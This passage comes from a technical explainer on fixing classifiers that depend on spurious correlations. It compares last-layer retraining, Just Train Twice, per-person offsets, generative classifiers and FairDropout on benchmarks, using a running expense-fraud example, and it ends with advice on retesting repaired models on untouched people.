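A repair that needs less computation changes only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the usual way, and it scored 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its score rose to 93.7%. Even a network whose training pictures contained no counterexamples scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on ordinary backgrounds. Both networks had learned to recognise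 the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

The repair is to fit a new logistic regression to the network's final features, using held-out examples in which all groups are equally common, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The new regression can only reweight features the network has already learned. In pictures of a digit above a car or truck, similar to those used by Shah and colleagues, the features predicted the vehicle well when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, but not when it matched in all of them.

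Pretraining also affects how well retraining only the last layer works. Alavi trained one network from scratch on pictures with four shortcuts, each stronger than the core feature. Retraining its last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. With a pretrained network and photographs of birds, retraining the last layer gave 95.7% and retraining the whole network gave 98.2%.

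The expense office would have too few examples. The smallest group has 20 claims, so a balanced set has 80, and the 20 fraudulent blue claims in it still come from one person.

### If nobody has labelled the groups

Some methods use a first model's errors to find the cases that break the link. The best known is Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. They train a model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E, and train a second model with the loss

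λ Σ_(i in E) ℓ_i + Σ_(i not in E) ℓ_i

where λ is greater than 1. Across four datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over plain training and closed 75% of the gap to group DRO.

In the original expense archive, a first model that has learned the blue rule gets only the 20 frauds on white forms wrong. Giving them more weight may help the second model learn other signs of fraud, but it will still learn the blue rule because none of the errors is on a blue form. Once the archive includes the 30 honest blue claims, the first model should get those wrong too. With λ = 3, they count as 90 claims against the employee's 60 fraudulent ones, so a blue form's chance of fraud in the weighted data falls to 40%.

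That works only if the first model hasn't memorised the 30 claims. If it has, it makes no errors on them, so they get no extra weight. Liu and colleagues stop training the first model early for this reason.

The method can backfire when a mark is rare. Suppose the first model misdiagnoses the only X-ray with "JOHN" written in the corner. The second model trains on that X-ray as if there were λ copies of it. Yang and colleagues found that a network generally relies more on a mark when more training examples carry it, so the extra weight could strengthen the link between the name and the diagnosis.

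The method still needs some group labels, because the developer uses worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose λ and the stopping time. *SAGE* (2026) lists the method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with these labels and 40.6% without them. Average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases, so a developer who checks only the average would not notice the difference.

### Keep one person's history with that person

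Group labels record the colour of the form, but not that a single person filed the 60 fraudulent claims on blue. A model can use this information if each person has an offset:

p = σ(w·x + b_person), with b_person drawn from N(0, τ²)

Here σ turns the score into a probability, as in logistic regression. The weights w apply to everybody, while each offset, which statisticians call a random intercept, applies to one person. The normal distribution acts as a penalty of b²/(2τ²), so a person gets a large offset only if their own records provide strong evidence for one. The 60 frauds can then raise the offset of the employee whose records contain them, instead of the weight on blue forms. A new employee's offset is zero.

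The table shows the estimated chance of fraud when a new employee files a claim on a blue form. Colour is the only feature, and a white form has a 2.1% chance of fraud. The weight on colour and the employee's offset both have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and the calculation ignores everybody else's offset.

| Model | Original archive | With 30 honest blue claims from other staff |
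|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 99% | 66% |
| Colour and per-person offsets | 62% | 3% |

Neither the offsets nor the extra claims are enough alone, since the classifier would still flag the new employee. Together they solve the problem.

The offsets do so little in the original archive because the employee and the form always appear together. Every blue claim has the same offset b and the same colour weight w, so the data determine only their sum. The penalties determine how the model divides that sum between them. If the colour weight has variance s², colour gets a share of s²/(s² + τ²), which is half when the variances are equal. If the developer penalises only the offsets, as is usual in statistics, colour gets the whole effect.

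Offsets suit data where each person's labels vary. In a study where each person has only one diagnosis, large offsets could fit every label and leave nothing for the shared weights to learn. In a neural network, the shared part of the model might also learn to recognise the person from the input, so the developer still has to test for that.

Offsets are one way of using identifiers in training. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recommend the general practice in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*. They treat each person as a separate domain, a source of data with its own distribution, and use the identifier to tell the domains apart. The identifier is usually available, because datasets often omit a patient's age and medical details for privacy but keep an anonymous number. Some of the methods they review penalise a network if its features reveal who the person is. Others train the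 network on some people and test it on different ones during the training process.

Their case rests partly on an inference from other fields, where generalising to new domains is harder without domain labels. The evidence on how to use identifiers is also mixed. Some methods try to remove identity from the features, but some EEG foundation models deliberately group recordings by person, which seems to help with later tasks. If each person has only one label, removing identity can also remove the diagnosis, as happens with linear erasure.

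### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and picks the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that this counteracts gradient starvation, because the model has to account for the whole input and so can't stop learning once an easy cue fits the labels. When they trained both kinds of model on online comments, the gradient from typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

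They compared several methods on five benchmarks, training every model from scratch and choosing the settings without group labels. The table gives accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon (tissue slides) and worst-group accuracy for the other four, including FMoW (satellite images) and CivilComments (toxic comments). Learning from Failure is another method that gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a first network.

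| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% | 66.3% | 31.0% | 49.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% | 61.4% |

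The generative classifier came first on all five, while each of the older repairs did worse than plain training on at least one. But it led by only half a point on CelebA, and its ordinary accuracy on CivilComments was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for plain training. The large lead on Waterbirds depends on training from scratch, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% from a pretrained network with no repair.

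Generative classifiers are also too slow for most practical uses, especially the image models, which must process each picture many times for every class. In simulations where the core feature was noisy, an ordinary classifier outperformed them on both familiar and shifted data.

The method probably would not stop a classifier from recognising people. Li, Kumar and Pathak think the method favours the features that agree with the label most consistently. If each patient has only one diagnosis, identity agrees with the label perfectly.

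### FairDropout

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) let a network memorise training examples and then remove the part that memorised them. They divide the neurons in one layer into a shared set, which is active for every example, and a reserve, from which each training example uses its own small, fixed selection. After training, they switch off the whole reserve. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the reserve on and about 80% with it off.

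They then ran FairDropout on five datasets without group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.9% on MetaShift (cats and dogs), from 66.4% to 70.3% on MNLI, and from 68.6% to 70.6% on a large set of chest X-rays. FairDropout scored 75.6% on CelebA and 77.8% on Waterbirds, but the size of those gains is unclear because the printed scores for plain training, 69.1% and 57.6%, appear to be swapped. The paper's own run of plain training on CelebA reached only about 45%.

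FairDropout ties neurons to each example rather than each person, so the employee's 60 claims would each have a different selection from the reserve. The shared neurons could still learn what the claims have in common. Giving all of a person's records the same selection would make the method more like per-person offsets, but these benchmarks don't show whether that would work.

### Do repairs beat well-tuned plain training?

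Alavi's November 2026 comparison used a pretrained ResNet-50 and the same optimiser for every method. Spawrious consists of dog pictures in which the link between breed and background changes after training. The table uses its two hardest versions. All three repairs had access to group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
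|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining beat plain training in every test, but Just Train Twice did worse than plain training on both versions of Spawrious. All three did badly on the pictures with four shortcuts, where the worst groups had almost no training examples. Last-layer retraining scored 43.6%, group DRO 34.4% and Just Train Twice 0.2%, compared with 70.9% for exact edits of all four cues. When a shortcut comes from one person's data, a group often has just as few training examples.

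Using one optimiser makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it doesn't show how much plain training would gain from careful tuning. That gain could be large. Published worst-group scores for plain training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds include 6.7% and 60.0% from Sagawa and colleagues and 74.1% from Alavi. A repair that scored 70% would seem a large improvement over 6.7% but would be worse than plain training at 74.1%. Before adopting a repair, a developer should tune the plain model with the same validation data and effort as the repaired one.

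### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study data with more than one shortcut. The background and the nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. After plain training, accuracy was 14.6 points lower when only the background was misleading and 11.3 points lower when only the object was.

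They then applied group DRO with only background labels. The loss from misleading backgrounds fell to 4.2 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose to 26.9. In the most extreme case, they used object labels to discard pictures until the groups were equal, and the loss from misleading backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With labels for both cues, every method they tried reduced both losses.

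The results of Just Train Twice depended on when the first model stopped training. After one pass through the data, that model relied mostly on the background, so its errors helped the second model with backgrounds but made it worse with objects. After two passes, the effect reversed.

Alavi explains part of this with a simple linear model. A feature that agrees with the label in a share ρ of cases adds ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts the same amount when it points to the wrong one. Suppose the core feature is right in 90% of cases, which gives it a weight of 2.20, and two cues, the background and the object, are each right in 95%, which gives each a weight of 2.94. If only the object is misleading, the score is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, and the classifier is right. After a repair removes the background's influence, the score is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74,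 and the classifier is wrong.

The object's weight hasn't changed in this example, but the background no longer cancels it out. When both cues are misleading, the score rises from −3.68 to −0.74. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve or hold steady while accuracy on another group falls. Alavi saw this in bird photographs with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Removing the background's influence raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

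Gradient starvation suggests another way this can happen, in which the second cue's weight actually grows. Once the easiest cue is gone, the residuals are large again, and the network can use them to learn the next easiest cue instead of the core feature.

### Repeat the tests on untouched people

The developer should check the repaired classifier on people whose records played no part in finding the cue, supplying counterexamples, retraining or tuning. Several of the earlier tests are worth repeating:

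- Counterfactual edits: copy honest claims onto blue forms, then change every other suspected cue, such as the old address, both alone and together with the colour. Include control edits.
- Subject-wise scores: compare recall and false alarms for each person, and accuracy for every combination of cues, with those of the original model.
- Permutation test: if the original model recognised people, repeat the entire repair on each set of shuffled labels.
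- Search for candidates: make new heat maps or lists of recurring concepts, because the repaired model may rely on a cue that the old one hardly used.
- Several training runs: retrain with different random seeds and test each model.

The retrained classifier will probably score lower on the old random test set, because the blue rule correctly classified every blue claim in the archive. The lower score is not a reason to reject the repair.

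Counterfactual tests should measure changes in the model's score as well as in its answers. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight shortcuts. A test that counted only changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, because when it altered one shortcut, the other seven kept the answer the same. Measuring changes in the score revealed all eight.

A clean result on a few cases also does not prove that the rule has gone. If the repaired classifier flags none of 30 honest blue claims from new people, its true false-alarm rate on such claims could still be almost 10%. The evidence is even weaker if those 30 claims came from only three people.
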